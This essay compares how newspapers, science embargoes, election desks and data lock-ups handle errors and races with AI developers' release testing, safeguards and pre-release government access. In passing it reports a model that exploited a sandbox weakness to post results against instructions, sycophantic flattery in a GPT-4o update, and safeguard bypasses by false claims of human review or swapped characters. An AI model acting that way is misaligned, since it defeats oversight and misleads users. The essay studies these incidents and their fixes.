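Newspapers have relied on corrections for far longer than AI developers have, but they rarely publish them. In Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, Maier reports that newspapers had corrected only 23 of 1,220 stories that their own sources called factually wrong, a rate of under 2%. Only about one source in ten had complained. Of the rest, some thought the error too small to matter, while others expected a correction to do little good or feared that the paper would retaliate.

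Sources said they had told newspapers about errors in 130 stories, and the newspapers corrected four of them, or 3%. Yet surveys found that most American editors and reporters believed newspapers "always" corrected detected errors. The Washington Post's ombudsman, who handled readers' complaints, found hundreds of unanswered correction requests, a few of them about five years old.

Many of these errors were trivial, so 2% is not the share of serious mistakes that newspapers correct. The correction rate also depends on how hard an organization tries. After National Public Radio adopted a stricter policy, it posted nearly as many corrections in one month as it had in the previous two years.

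A published correction still has to reach the people who saw the mistake. *Journalism corrections in theory and practice* (News Co/Lab, 2019), a review of the research, concludes that corrected stories never reach as far as the originals on social media. NBC New York wrongly tweeted that police had ordered its helicopter away from the Occupy Wall Street protests, and fewer people saw its corrections than the original tweet (Poynter, 2012). *Lies, Damn Lies, and Viral Content* (Silverman, 2015) found that lies spread much farther than the truth online.

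In an American Press Institute survey of Twitter users, 43% of those who had come across a false tweet said that a later tweet from the same source had alerted them to the mistake, and 62% had found out from a source outside Twitter. The survey could not count people who still believed a false tweet, because they would not have reported seeing one.

Corrections work well on people who do see them. *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) showed 2,862 Americans an imitation Twitter feed that included a report from CBC, the Canadian broadcaster, about a Canadian who had become an executioner for the Islamic State. Participants then saw a second feed that contained, depending on their group, a retraction from CBC, a message from an outsider doubting the story, both, or neither.

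Without a correction, 63.3% of participants thought the claim was somewhat or very accurate. The outsider's message reduced this to 53.2%, and CBC's retraction reduced it to 19.0%. The table compares each group with the people who saw no correction, on four-point scales for accuracy and trust.

| What participants saw | Gain in accuracy of belief | Loss of trust in CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC's retraction | 0.86 | 0.11 |
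| An outsider's doubts | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| The retraction first, then the doubts | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| The doubts first, then the retraction | 0.57 | 0.14 |

The loss of trust was small, but it gives outlets a reason to keep quiet, especially if they expect nobody to notice the mistake. Even after an outsider had raised doubts, CBC lost more trust by retracting. The comparison is not quite fair to outsiders, because CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short, while the outsider only questioned the source.

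The experiment used one unfamiliar outlet and one story that mattered little to most participants. Each feed contained only five tweets, so the retraction was hard to miss. Freitag and colleagues didn't measure what participants believed weeks later, and News Co/Lab warns that the original error often stays in memory.

These results suggest that corrections fail mainly because outlets don't publish them or readers don't see them. CBC's retraction removed about 70% of the false belief among people who saw it. At that rate, a retraction that reached 40% of a story's original readers would remove about 28% of the false belief overall. An AI developer that runs its own model can change it for every user at once, whether or not they see an announcement, but the developer still has to notice the fault and decide to act.

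### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known repair shows how quickly a released model can be corrected. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT responded by celebrating hunger.

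The sycophancy came from training, in which OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the new score weakened the influence of the main one, which had limited sycophancy. Other changes, including some to the model's use of memory, had looked good separately but may have made the problem worse in combination.

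Before launch, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour, and users in a small trial (an A/B test) seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time but had not added a test for it to the launch process. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good results and decided to launch.

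OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, users' reactions and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. Late that night, OpenAI reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. The first repair came about three days after the rollout started, and the full repair about five days after. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so many people may have encountered the fault.

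OpenAI fixed the fault quickly, and far better than a newspaper's usual record, but the case is weaker evidence for releasing early than it appears. OpenAI already knew about sycophancy, and its testers had sensed that something was wrong. A suitable test, or more attention to the testers, might have caught the fault before it reached hundreds of millions of people. The small trial missed it because OpenAI was measuring whether users liked the answers, and people like flattery.

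It is not good evidence about racing either. OpenAI's account doesn't mention a rival or a deadline. Running the same tests for longer would probably have produced the same good scores, although someone might have used the extra time to investigate the testers' concerns.

OpenAI responded mostly by strengthening its pre-release checks. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and let problems with behaviour such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when the numbers looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. The company still argued that real use helps to reveal subtle or new problems, but for severe dangers it already knew about, it relied on extensive testing before launch rather than on fixes afterwards.

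The company also admitted that it had not announced the update properly because it had expected the effects to be subtle. Maier describes a similar problem at news sites that "scrub" their errors by deleting a story without explanation. A developer can fix a hosted model without telling users, who then don't learn that they may have acted on bad advice.

### Learning from limited use in 2026

A more recent case supports a slower form of iterative deployment. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for long periods, which the company first gave to a limited number of staff. In one exercise, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the task's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness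 in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted the results on GitHub. Earlier models had stopped when they met such barriers.

OpenAI paused staff access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that examines whole sequences of actions, since each step can look harmless alone. When the company replayed situations where the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access. In July it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

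OpenAI concluded that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," and this case supports that conclusion better than the GPT-4o update does. The existing tests had missed the failures, and limited use revealed them before any customer had the model. But a developer that lets a small group use a model for weeks, stops to repair it and then resumes the trial will release it later than one that skips this stage. A race could shorten this stage just as it could shorten testing.

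Repairing one model's faults can also leave a similar danger elsewhere in the company. In the same month as the repairs, other tests at OpenAI led to the break-in at Hugging Face. The new safeguards may not have covered those tests, so the break-in does not show that the safeguards failed.

OpenAI quickly closed the unauthorized post but could not fully undo it, because other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. The method was a harmless improvement in training small language models, but a stolen password would have spread just as easily.

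Corrections to a system card may not reach people who read the original. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's health scores in September 2026, 19 days after releasing the model. Changing the document was easy, but a customer who had read it on launch day and chosen the model had little reason to read it again.

### When a correction can replace a check

Correcting a fault after release can replace a check before release only if someone notices the fault, the developer can reach every copy of the model, and the harm is reversible. Whether these conditions hold depends on the fault.

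| | Flattering chatbot | Hosted model that helps attackers | Dangerous model that anyone can download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the developer notice? | Probably, if the flattery is obvious | Possibly not, since attackers won't complain | Possibly not, since it cannot monitor private use |
| Can it reach every copy? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is the harm reversible? | Often, but not always | Often not | Often not |

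The flattering chatbot comes closest to meeting all three conditions. Most people who received silly praise in April 2025 could ignore it, though someone who stopped taking medicine on a chatbot's advice might suffer lasting harm. Users also may not report such a fault. Those in OpenAI's trial liked the update, so a slightly less flattering version might have drawn few complaints and stayed available for months.

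When a model can help attackers, the time until someone notices a gap in its safeguards matters most. Suppose, for illustration, that an average of two people a month would use such a gap to get serious help with a weapon. If the developer closed it in five days, there would be about a 70% chance that nobody had used it yet. If it lasted eleven months, as one in Anthropic's classifiers did, about 22 people would have used it. Nobody has shown that anyone exploited Anthropic's gap. Closing a gap does not take back the help that people have already received, whereas scientists could replace a hurried protein structure with a better one, even if it took years.

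A developer can reduce this danger by first releasing the model to a small group of vetted users and monitoring how they use it. That limits how many people can exploit a fault, but vetted users may be the least likely to try. Developers still need to test for known dangers before release and monitor for unknown ones afterwards.

Mistakes are hardest to correct in downloadable models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. The developers can release a safer version later, but anyone who has downloaded the dangerous one can keep using it.

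Even ordinary software is hard to repair once copies are on other people's computers. *The Attack of the Clones* examines 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten popular Windows programs on 8.4 million computers. By the time attackers had a working way to exploit a flaw, typically no more than 14% of the vulnerable computers had the patch. Some owners had patched one copy of a program without realizing that another on the same computer was still vulnerable. Jo notes that the WannaCry attack of 2017 paralysed hospitals in England even though Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier. Most of these owners presumably wanted to be safe, whereas someone who downloads an AI model to misuse it has every reason to refuse a repair.

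People can also remove a downloaded model's safeguards by training it further. OpenAI's post on safety therefore says that anyone releasing weights should consider how a malicious person could modify them, including by fine-tuning. A developer would have to run fine-tuning tests before publishing the weights, because it could not withdraw them if later tests went badly.

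## How embargoes hold back races in news and science

Longer checks make sense when a mistake is irreversible, but an outlet or developer that waits alone may lose to a rival. Science reporters have dealt with this problem since the 1920s by agreeing with their sources to wait and publish at the same time.

### How a journal embargo works

A scientific journal offers the embargo and sets its terms. According to the University of Illinois Press page for *Embargoed Science*, a book by the journalist and scholar Vincent Kiernan, journals send advance copies of their articles to hundreds and sometimes thousands of journalists several days before the embargo ends. Most major journals also supply the authors' contact details, so reporters can interview them and ask other scientists whether the result is convincing.

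The big journals lift their embargoes on fixed days of the week. According to Scientific American's *How the FDA Manipulates the Media*, stories from the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA) appear on Tuesdays, those from Nature on Wednesdays and those from Science on Thursdays. Reporters asked for the embargo system. Kiernan told the magazine that scientists had needed persuading, though their institutions soon learned to use embargoes to control the timing of coverage.

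If an outlet publishes early, the journal may lift the embargo for everyone, which shortens the offender's lead. Ivan Oransky, who teaches journalism at New York University, records such cases on his blog, Embargo Watch. *We asked them to honor our embargo, but they chose not to* describes how the Guardian published a story about a study of mantis shrimp larvae early in the morning instead of waiting until 11 p.m. The journal then lifted the embargo early.

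The journal can also stop sending advance copies to a newspaper that breaks an embargo. Suppose the newspaper gets one useful story a week from the journal, and publishing one of them early is worth as much as five ordinary stories. The newspaper would lose 26 stories in a six-month ban, so it should wait. But if the early story were worth 50 ordinary ones, the ban would not deter it.

Journals have also punished reporters who had not broken an embargo. According to Embargo Watch, JAMA blacklisted the reporter Pat Anstett in 2002 for a story about a forthcoming study, although she had relied on independent reporting, not embargoed material. JAMA could not prevent such reporting, but it could withhold advance copies from reporters who did it.

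### Whether waiting makes stories more accurate

Knight Science Journalism defends embargoes because they give reporters more time to get a story right by easing the pressure to rush into print. Most science and medical journalists agree, according to an essay for the American Physical Society that Kiernan adapted from his book. Kiernan disagrees, arguing that reporters who work by the same habits will probably make the same mistakes in a week as in a day, and that those who get several days may fit the story around other work and hardly use the extra time. Even Peter Wrobel of Nature conceded that most stories don't need three days.

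Kiernan also argues that other reporters manage without embargoes when they cover plane crashes, tax bills and Supreme Court decisions. But a few years later, CNN and Fox misreported the Court's health care ruling within minutes, while Bloomberg got it right by reading one more page. A ten-minute embargo would probably have prevented that error. Most of an embargo's benefit may therefore come in the first minutes or hours, which would fit Kiernan's view that reporters don't need a week.

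Neither side has counted errors with and without embargoes. Physics World reports that after an embargo on a NASA finding was broken, the journal Science quickly published the paper to clarify premature stories of varying accuracy. This fits the view that hurry causes mistakes, but the reporters might have made some of them anyway. A researcher could compare errors in stories about papers whose embargoes were broken with errors in stories about similar papers whose embargoes held. Outlets probably break embargoes on the most exciting papers, which may also be the easiest to exaggerate, so the comparison would have to allow for that.

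### What the source gains

An embargo also brings a journal publicity. Yong (2009) explains in *Does science journalism falter or flourish under embargo?* that embargoes are why so much science news appears in many outlets at once. The American Geophysical Union publishes without embargoes, and according to an article in Physics Today, its papers reach reporters on no fixed schedule and have to compete for space with all the other news. The article expresses envy of the "automatic access" that Science and Nature have.

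Kiernan thinks the steady supply of embargoed papers leads reporters to cover the same few journals, whether or not the research is important, and leaves them less time to investigate fraud or the mistreatment of patients. Discover reports that Richard Horton, the editor of the Lancet, criticized embargoes at a 2009 debate for giving power to journals, even though the Lancet had used them for years.

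Kiernan would abolish embargoes and let everyone report a paper as soon as it has passed peer review. In an interview with WNYC Studios, Kiernan predicted that outlets would then run fewer stories about single studies, and welcomed that. The interviewer, Bob Garfield, asked what a science writer should tell an editor who has just seen the story in the Washington Post. Kiernan replied that the study might or might not be important. That answer is reasonable, but questions like the editor's also start races between outlets, and abolishing embargoes would make them more common.

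A source has far more control under a "close-hold" embargo, which forbids reporters from seeking outside comment before they publish. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used one in January 2011 for new rules on medical devices. After health journalists protested, the FDA adopted a policy that allowed reporters to consult outsiders who agreed to keep the information secret. Scientific American obtained documents showing that the FDA used close-hold embargoes again in 2014.

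One close-hold embargo covered the launch of a public health advertising campaign in February 2014. The FDA invited ten reporters from leading outlets to a briefing, and every outlet except the New York Times ran a story the next day. Only NPR, which published hours after the others, and CNN, in an update, included new comments from anyone outside the FDA. Two months later, the agency briefed a similar group on rules for electronic cigarettes and heard that one of the reporters was trying to talk to a member of Congress. It threatened to exclude anyone who broke the terms from future briefings. The FDA's media office later promised to stop using close-hold embargoes, according to MercatorNet's *Manipulating science news*.

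Embargo terms that limit whom reporters can consult can defeat the purpose of waiting. In 2014 the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics gave about a dozen reporters early news of a claimed detection of gravitational waves from the beginning of the universe. They could talk only to scientists who had already seen the papers, and the centre's list of these scientists included theorists but no experimentalists. The reporters had time to check the claim but could not ask experimentalists, the people most likely to notice that the signal came from cosmic dust. An external evaluator with a month's access to an AI model would be in a similar position if the developer decided whom it could consult.

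### The German surrender in 1945

The best-known broken embargo, which had nothing to do with accuracy, covered Germany's surrender to the Allies in a schoolhouse in Reims, France, at 2:41 a.m. on 7 May 1945. Edward Kennedy of the Associated Press was one of 17 reporters who watched. On the flight there, a US general had made the reporters promise to publish nothing until Allied headquarters gave permission.

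According to the Daily Herald's *AP apologizes for firing reporter over WWII scoop*, the reporters expected to wait a few hours, but the Allies extended the delay to 36 hours so that Stalin could hold a second ceremony in Berlin. At 2:03 p.m., German officials announced the surrender by radio from Flensburg, which the Allies controlled. Kennedy concluded that Allied censors must have approved the broadcast. He told the chief American censor that he could no longer hold the story, and the censor waved him off.

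Kennedy thought about it for 15 minutes, then called the AP's London office on a military phone that the censors did not monitor. He did not mention the embargo to his editors, and the AP published the story within minutes. The censors still refused to let the other reporters send theirs, so the AP had the story to itself for a day. Kennedy had a reason to distrust such agreements. The Conversation recounts that he had agreed in 1943 to hold back a story about General George Patton, and someone else published it first.

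The military punished Kennedy and the AP by expelling him from France and briefly stopping the agency from sending any news from Europe. After the military lifted the AP's suspension, more than 50 other war correspondents signed a letter asking for it to be restored. The AP publicly rebuked Kennedy and later fired him. Its general manager, Kent Cooper, held that a reporter must keep a pledge for as long as the people who imposed it consider it in force.

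In 2012 the AP's chief executive, Tom Curley, apologized and said Kennedy "did everything just right." He argued that the delay served politics and no longer protected troops. Kennedy's successor in Europe, Wes Gallagher, told General Eisenhower in 1945 that he would have done the same but would have phoned him first. Gallagher's view seems the fairest, because the other 16 reporters had kept their word and lost the story by doing so. The case also suggests that people are less willing to keep an agreement to wait once they stop believing in the reason for it.

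### Hiding rivals' calls on election night

After the networks wrongly called Florida in 2000, some tried to keep their analysts from knowing what competitors had done. The Los Angeles Times' *ABC News Acts to Avoid Election Gaffes* reports that ABC decided to keep the people who made its projections from seeing a television. Its president, David Westin, wanted their work "uncontaminated by competitive pressures," and repeated to the U.S. Congress that ABC should have insulated them better. NBC also isolated its desk, and by 2004 it had removed the television monitors, according to Roll Call's *Networks Promise Cautious Tone in All-Night Coverage* (2004).

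CBS received the opposite advice. Next TV's *Coulda, shoulda* describes a review that recommended moving the network's decision desk into the studio, under a senior manager who could "withstand the competitive pressure." In 2000 the desk had worked three floors away and had not taken account of the news coming out of Florida. Isolation can therefore keep out useful facts as well as pressure. NBC reduced this problem by hiding only other networks' broadcasts. Its chief analyst said in Next TV's *Getting It Right* that he would see only his own graphics and NBC's broadcasts.

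A rival network's election call is most useful to an analyst if the rival has different data. In the 2000 election all the networks used the same figures, so analysts would have lost almost no information if rivals' calls had been hidden from them. An AI developer could follow NBC's approach by keeping rivals' planned launch dates from the staff who judge its test results, though its executives would still know the dates.

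The networks also agreed not to call a state before a fixed time. Since 1985 they had promised to wait until most of a state's polling places had closed. According to Next TV's *News Nets outline Election Night revamps*, the five networks and the AP now promised to wait until all of them had closed. The new rule would have delayed the first Florida call by only 11 minutes, and ABC's televised call was wrong even though it came after the last polls had closed. The rule does more to stop early calls from influencing people who have not yet voted than to prevent wrong calls.

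A required level of confidence protects viewers only if the underlying estimate is sound. NBC News said in 2020 that its desk projected no race until it was at least 99.5% confident of the winner, but the shared model in 2000 had given Gore a higher chance than that of winning Florida.

Another safeguard keeps most journalists from seeing early exit polls. Pew Research Center explains that bloggers had been leaking partial results, which might discourage people from voting. The networks and the AP therefore put the data in a windowless "quarantine room" and took away the phones of the few people allowed inside. Time's *A Brief History of Exit Polling* says the group had to stay in the room until 5 p.m. with no internet. Poynter's *Exit poll data will be examined in 'quarantine room'* reports that on one election day the analysts entered at 11 a.m. In November 2026 the early data were still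 strictly embargoed until 5 p.m., according to ABC News' *What you need to know about the Election Day Voter Poll* (2026).

The networks found it harder to keep a vaguer promise. Before the 2004 election they said they would not call states that were too close, but UPI's *Too close to call?* (2004) describes Fox calling Ohio for Bush while others held back. Fox's call was correct, but networks can honestly disagree about whether a race is too close, which is harder to check than whether a state was called before its polls closed. A developer's promise to test a model "adequately" would be just as hard to enforce.

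Fox made another early call in 2020, when it projected that Joe Biden would win Arizona. Axios' *How media decision desks declare history* (2024) reports that Donald Trump needed about 61% of the remaining votes to win the state and got 59%. The AP followed within hours, but CNN, ABC, CBS and NBC waited until nine days after the election. In 2000, the other networks had followed Fox within five minutes. By 2020, the four networks got their vote counts from a different supplier than the AP, so they may have waited partly because they had different data. Still, their wait shows that a decision desk can let a rival stay ahead for days.

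The safeguards limit when and how the networks compete to call races first, but the competition continues and being first still has some value. Edison Research's *Election Day Coverage* advertises that in 2022 the pool it supplies called 296 House races before the AP, while the AP was first in 73.

### Locked rooms for economic data

Government statistics can move markets within seconds, so the US Labor Department used to let reporters read them early in a supervised room called a lock-up. The reporters wrote their stories there and could send them only at the official release time. About a dozen news organizations had permission to attend, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

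The Labor Department became worried about leaks, so it tightened its rules in 2012 and banned reporters' own computers. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press quotes a Bloomberg News lawyer who objected that this threatened the public's access to fast and accurate information. CFJC Today's *Labor Department limits news outlets’ use of embargoed data* describes a Sandia National Laboratories study that concluded hackers were a more likely source of any leaks than the press room.

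The lock-up gave reporters time to check their stories, but it also created a new race. According to a February notice in the Federal Register (2020), some news organizations loaded the figures into their systems in advance and sold high-speed feeds to traders, whose computers could act on them automatically. The public had to wait to download the same figures from a website. The department's inspector general advised it to remove this advantage or consider ending the lock-ups. According to a second notice in the Federal Register, which announced their end in May, some organizations were still advertising the advantage to clients.

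The department had already closed the room in March 2020 because of the pandemic and released two monthly employment reports directly online. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that press stories appeared only slightly later than before, and in at least one case earlier. This is good evidence that the public got the news with little delay, but it doesn't show whether the stories contained more errors.

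Publishing data directly on government websites also has problems. Critics quoted by CFJC Today warned that the fastest traders would get the data before anyone else. BNN Bloomberg (2020) reports that after the US Department of Agriculture scaled back its lock-ups in 2018, its website once showed an error message for about six minutes after the release time.

### Protecting scientists who come second

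Embargoes control when reporters publish, but they don't ease the race among scientists to finish the research. Some journals have tried to reduce the harm to scientists who lose that race. In 2018 the editors of PLOS Biology announced that they would consider a paper that confirmed or extended a rival's study if its authors submitted it within six months of the rival's publication. The paper must still meet the journal's other standards, but the editors will not reject it merely for coming second.

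This policy doesn't depend on an agreement to wait, so there is no agreement for anyone to break. It also addresses a real loss, since papers that came second in the protein races Hill and Stein studied were less likely to appear in a top journal. The simulation by Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan also supports the policy, because competition reduced the studies' sample sizes less when second results earned larger rewards. But one journal cannot make other scientists cite the second paper as often as the first, and six months is short for a team that is far behind.

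In Qi's model of AI releases, the leading developer also waits longer to release when coming first brings a smaller advantage, but even a tiny advantage makes it hurry. Protecting developers that come second would therefore reduce the hurry without ending it.

### When agreements to wait hold

Agreements to wait are strongest when one source controls access to the information, everyone sees a breach at once, the same parties will need each other again, and no strong outsider is free to publish. Few agreements meet all four conditions.

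| | Journal embargo | German surrender, 1945 | Poll-closing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one source control access? | Mostly | Not after the German broadcast | No, each network makes its own calls |
| Is a breach visible at once? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Will the parties need each other again? | Yes, every week | Less than before, with the war ending | Yes, at every election |
| Can a strong outsider publish first? | Sometimes | Yes, German radio did | Hardly, since the major networks and the AP all joined |

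The poll-closing rule suggests that an agreement can survive without a single source if every major competitor joins and the rule is clear. Congress was also watching, and some members wanted to go further and make polls close at the same time nationwide. Journal embargoes may be getting weaker, because scientists increasingly post papers online before a journal publishes them. Kiernan's essay mentions that the science editor Tom Siegfried checked physics archives every night for such papers. Kiernan also predicts that reporters around the world with less at stake in the system will be more tempted to break embargoes.

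AI developers would find the conditions harder to meet. They deal repeatedly with the same rivals, customers and evaluators, but outsiders can immediately see only a launch, not a skipped test. No single body controls access to frontier models the way a journal controls access to its papers, although governments that receive some models before release could take on part of that role. A developer outside the agreement could also release a comparable model while the others waited. Each developer owns the model it is waiting to release, unlike a reporter with an embargoed paper, so the threat of losing future access would do little to deter it from releasing early.

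## Promises and rules that make AI developers wait

AI developers' own promises, early access for governments and vetted users, and a few laws already serve part of the purpose of an embargo. In 2026 some developers also proposed limits that all developers would follow.

### Promises with an exception for rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed OpenAI to relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

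A journal does something similar when it lifts an embargo for everyone after one newspaper breaks it. That is fair to the newspapers that waited, and it does little further harm because the news is already out. A second dangerous model can do further harm, because the two models may have different weak spots and an attacker refused by one can try the other. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

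Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026. Jared Kaplan defended the decision by treating the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be safer if all companies stopped, but a company that stops alone only loses.

The researcher Geoffrey Irving rejects that description in a comment Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. He thinks the danger is now great enough that it makes sense for a company to stop even if it is the only one, and that each company that stops makes stopping easier for the next.

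Much of this disagreement is about numbers. Suppose stopping alone would cost a developer $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost it $200 billion. If continuing raises the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points, the expected loss is $4 billion and the developer should continue. If it raises the chance by ten points, the expected loss is $20 billion and the developer should stop, whatever its rivals do. Kaplan's argument is strongest if a rival would cause the same catastrophe anyway, because the developer then adds almost nothing to the risk. Irving accepts that the case for stopping alone depends on how dangerous the situation is. Mowshowitz was not yet convinced in August, but was much less sure than two weeks earlier.

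In Qi's model, an unenforceable promise does not change the release time, which stays at 0.38 months. If each firm could see the other break its promise and punish it, both could wait until 2.40 months. Qi takes Anthropic's change of policy as confirmation that firms abandon such promises under competition. But that is only one case, and nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic delayed training its next model.

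In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders told OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, quoting their own policies in a letter that Mowshowitz reprints. Meta had said it would "stop development" of a model that reached a critical level of risk it could not reduce. OpenAI had said it would "halt further development" until it had strong safeguards. Sanders also quoted the promise that Anthropic had removed six months earlier. Such a letter can embarrass a company, but the company still decides whether a model has crossed the threshold, and it can rewrite the policy.

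OpenAI writes in *Our principles* that it expects periods when it will have to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. It also expects to change its principles as it learns more, and promises to explain when and why it does.

### Government testing before release

The US government gets early access to many models through developers' voluntary agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). SecureWorld says every major American developer participates, but Meta is not among the five it names.

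CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments. Developers sometimes gave it versions with weakened safeguards so that it could see what the models would do with fewer restrictions. Some of this work led to fixes. Anthropic, for example, fixed weaknesses in its safeguards after earlier tests in which testers got past them by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request or by substituting characters.

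Developers only lend CAISI their models, and the agreements give it no power to stop a launch. CAISI also has no permanent legal standing, and it lost a new director after four days when White House officials objected to the director's ties to Anthropic.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 added a window for the government to access models with advanced hacking ability before their release. The director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of classified tests, which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the general public would get it later still. Trump had pulled an earlier version of the order over fears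 that it could hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. One draft had allowed 90 days.

The 30-day window contains about 21 working days, just enough for the 20 business days that the European Union's code describes as appropriate. But 30 days is the maximum, and there is no minimum. A developer could hand over a model for two days, or not at all, because the order rules out any compulsory licence or clearance. Levi and colleagues think that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners themselves. A reporter who fears losing advance copies has a similar reason to cooperate. That incentive may not be enough for a developer that has few government customers and expects a rival to launch next week.

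Outsiders would also struggle to spot breaches, because they cannot see the classified tests that determine which models the order covers and may never learn how long the government had a model.

### Giving defenders the first copy

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, and gave it only to selected partners. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used the model to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser before any public release of the model, roughly ten times as many as Mozilla had found with Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI has also used limited releases, including for GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT-5.6.

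The developer chooses these partners and can drop any that misbehave, as it can with journalists who get advance copies. Journalists use the time to check a story, but the partners use it to repair software that the model could help someone attack, which makes the eventual launch less dangerous. The arrangement restricts fewer people than an embargo does, because it delays access for the developer's other customers but does not stop a rival from releasing a similar model to everyone.

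A staged release lets a developer claim to be first without giving the model to the public. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview nine weeks before it released Fable 5. But Qi expects rivalry to shorten the limited stage, because during it the developer misses out on sales to everyone outside the group with early access.

Landolt and colleagues calculated how long defenders should have a new model to themselves. In their model, a defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and send it out. An attacker only has to find the flaw and write a program that exploits it, or can work backwards from a finished patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and a better AI model raises its chance of success. A step with a chance p takes 1/p weeks on average. With Mythos Preview, the attacker's two steps have chances of 0.31 and 0.26, so an exploit takes

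1/0.31 + 1/0.26 ≈ 7.1 weeks

The table applies the same sum to both sides. A side without Mythos Preview uses Claude Opus 4.6.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender sends out a patch | Attacker has a working exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Both sides | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Only the defender | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

If the attacker and defender get the new model at the same time, both work faster, but the attacker's lead doubles from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only the defender has it, the patch comes out first, but users take about nine more weeks to install it, and attackers can still reach some of them during that time.

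Landolt and colleagues found that when there were two flaws to fix, the best head start was 24 weeks, which reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with an immediate public release. When they varied the chances of success to reflect their uncertainty, some head start was still better than none in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on which model replaced which.

The case for some head start is much stronger than the case for 168 days. Landolt and colleagues got the weekly chances by having GPT-5.1 play a panel of five security experts, and they chose the cost of delay themselves because no public data exist. They also left out competition between developers. If a rival released an equally capable model to everyone after six weeks, attackers would have it too, and the remaining 18 weeks would cost the first developer sales while protecting hardly anyone. They also ignored safeguards,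 although a developer can release a model to the public sooner if it reliably refuses to help attackers.

A government can also reverse a release. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw both Fable, which had been widely available, and the restricted version of Mythos. Export controls give the government far more power than the voluntary order does, but they determine who may have a model and do not give evaluators more time with it before release.

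### What the law requires before a launch

American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model when they release it. Qi points out that the law does not require quality testing. The governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements, in 2024. New York's RAISE Act also centres on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents.

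A developer that tested a model for two days and truthfully said so could therefore comply with California's law, as long as its own framework did not promise more testing. Because the law requires developers to follow their frameworks, it gives their promises some legal force, but it also gives developers a reason to promise less.

Some of the people who asked for disclosure laws no longer think those laws are enough. In June, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that transparency laws and similar steps had felt like all that was possible at the time. The lead lawmakers behind three of the strongest state laws went further in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They wrote that coordinated efforts to pace AI were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and urged developers to agree on a framework immediately.

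The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and to report serious incidents. Qi puts the threshold at 10^25 computing operations in training. The Act doesn't say how many days testing must last, and regulators could enforce these duties only from August 2026, so there is little evidence of how strictly they will. A developer could also launch elsewhere first and finish its European paperwork later.

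China's formal requirements are the strictest. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. Qi calls this the only working system of compulsory approval before release. American developers often cite Chinese rivals as the reason they cannot wait, but those rivals must also wait for approval at home. The approval requirement alone does not establish how much the assessment reveals about dangerous abilities.

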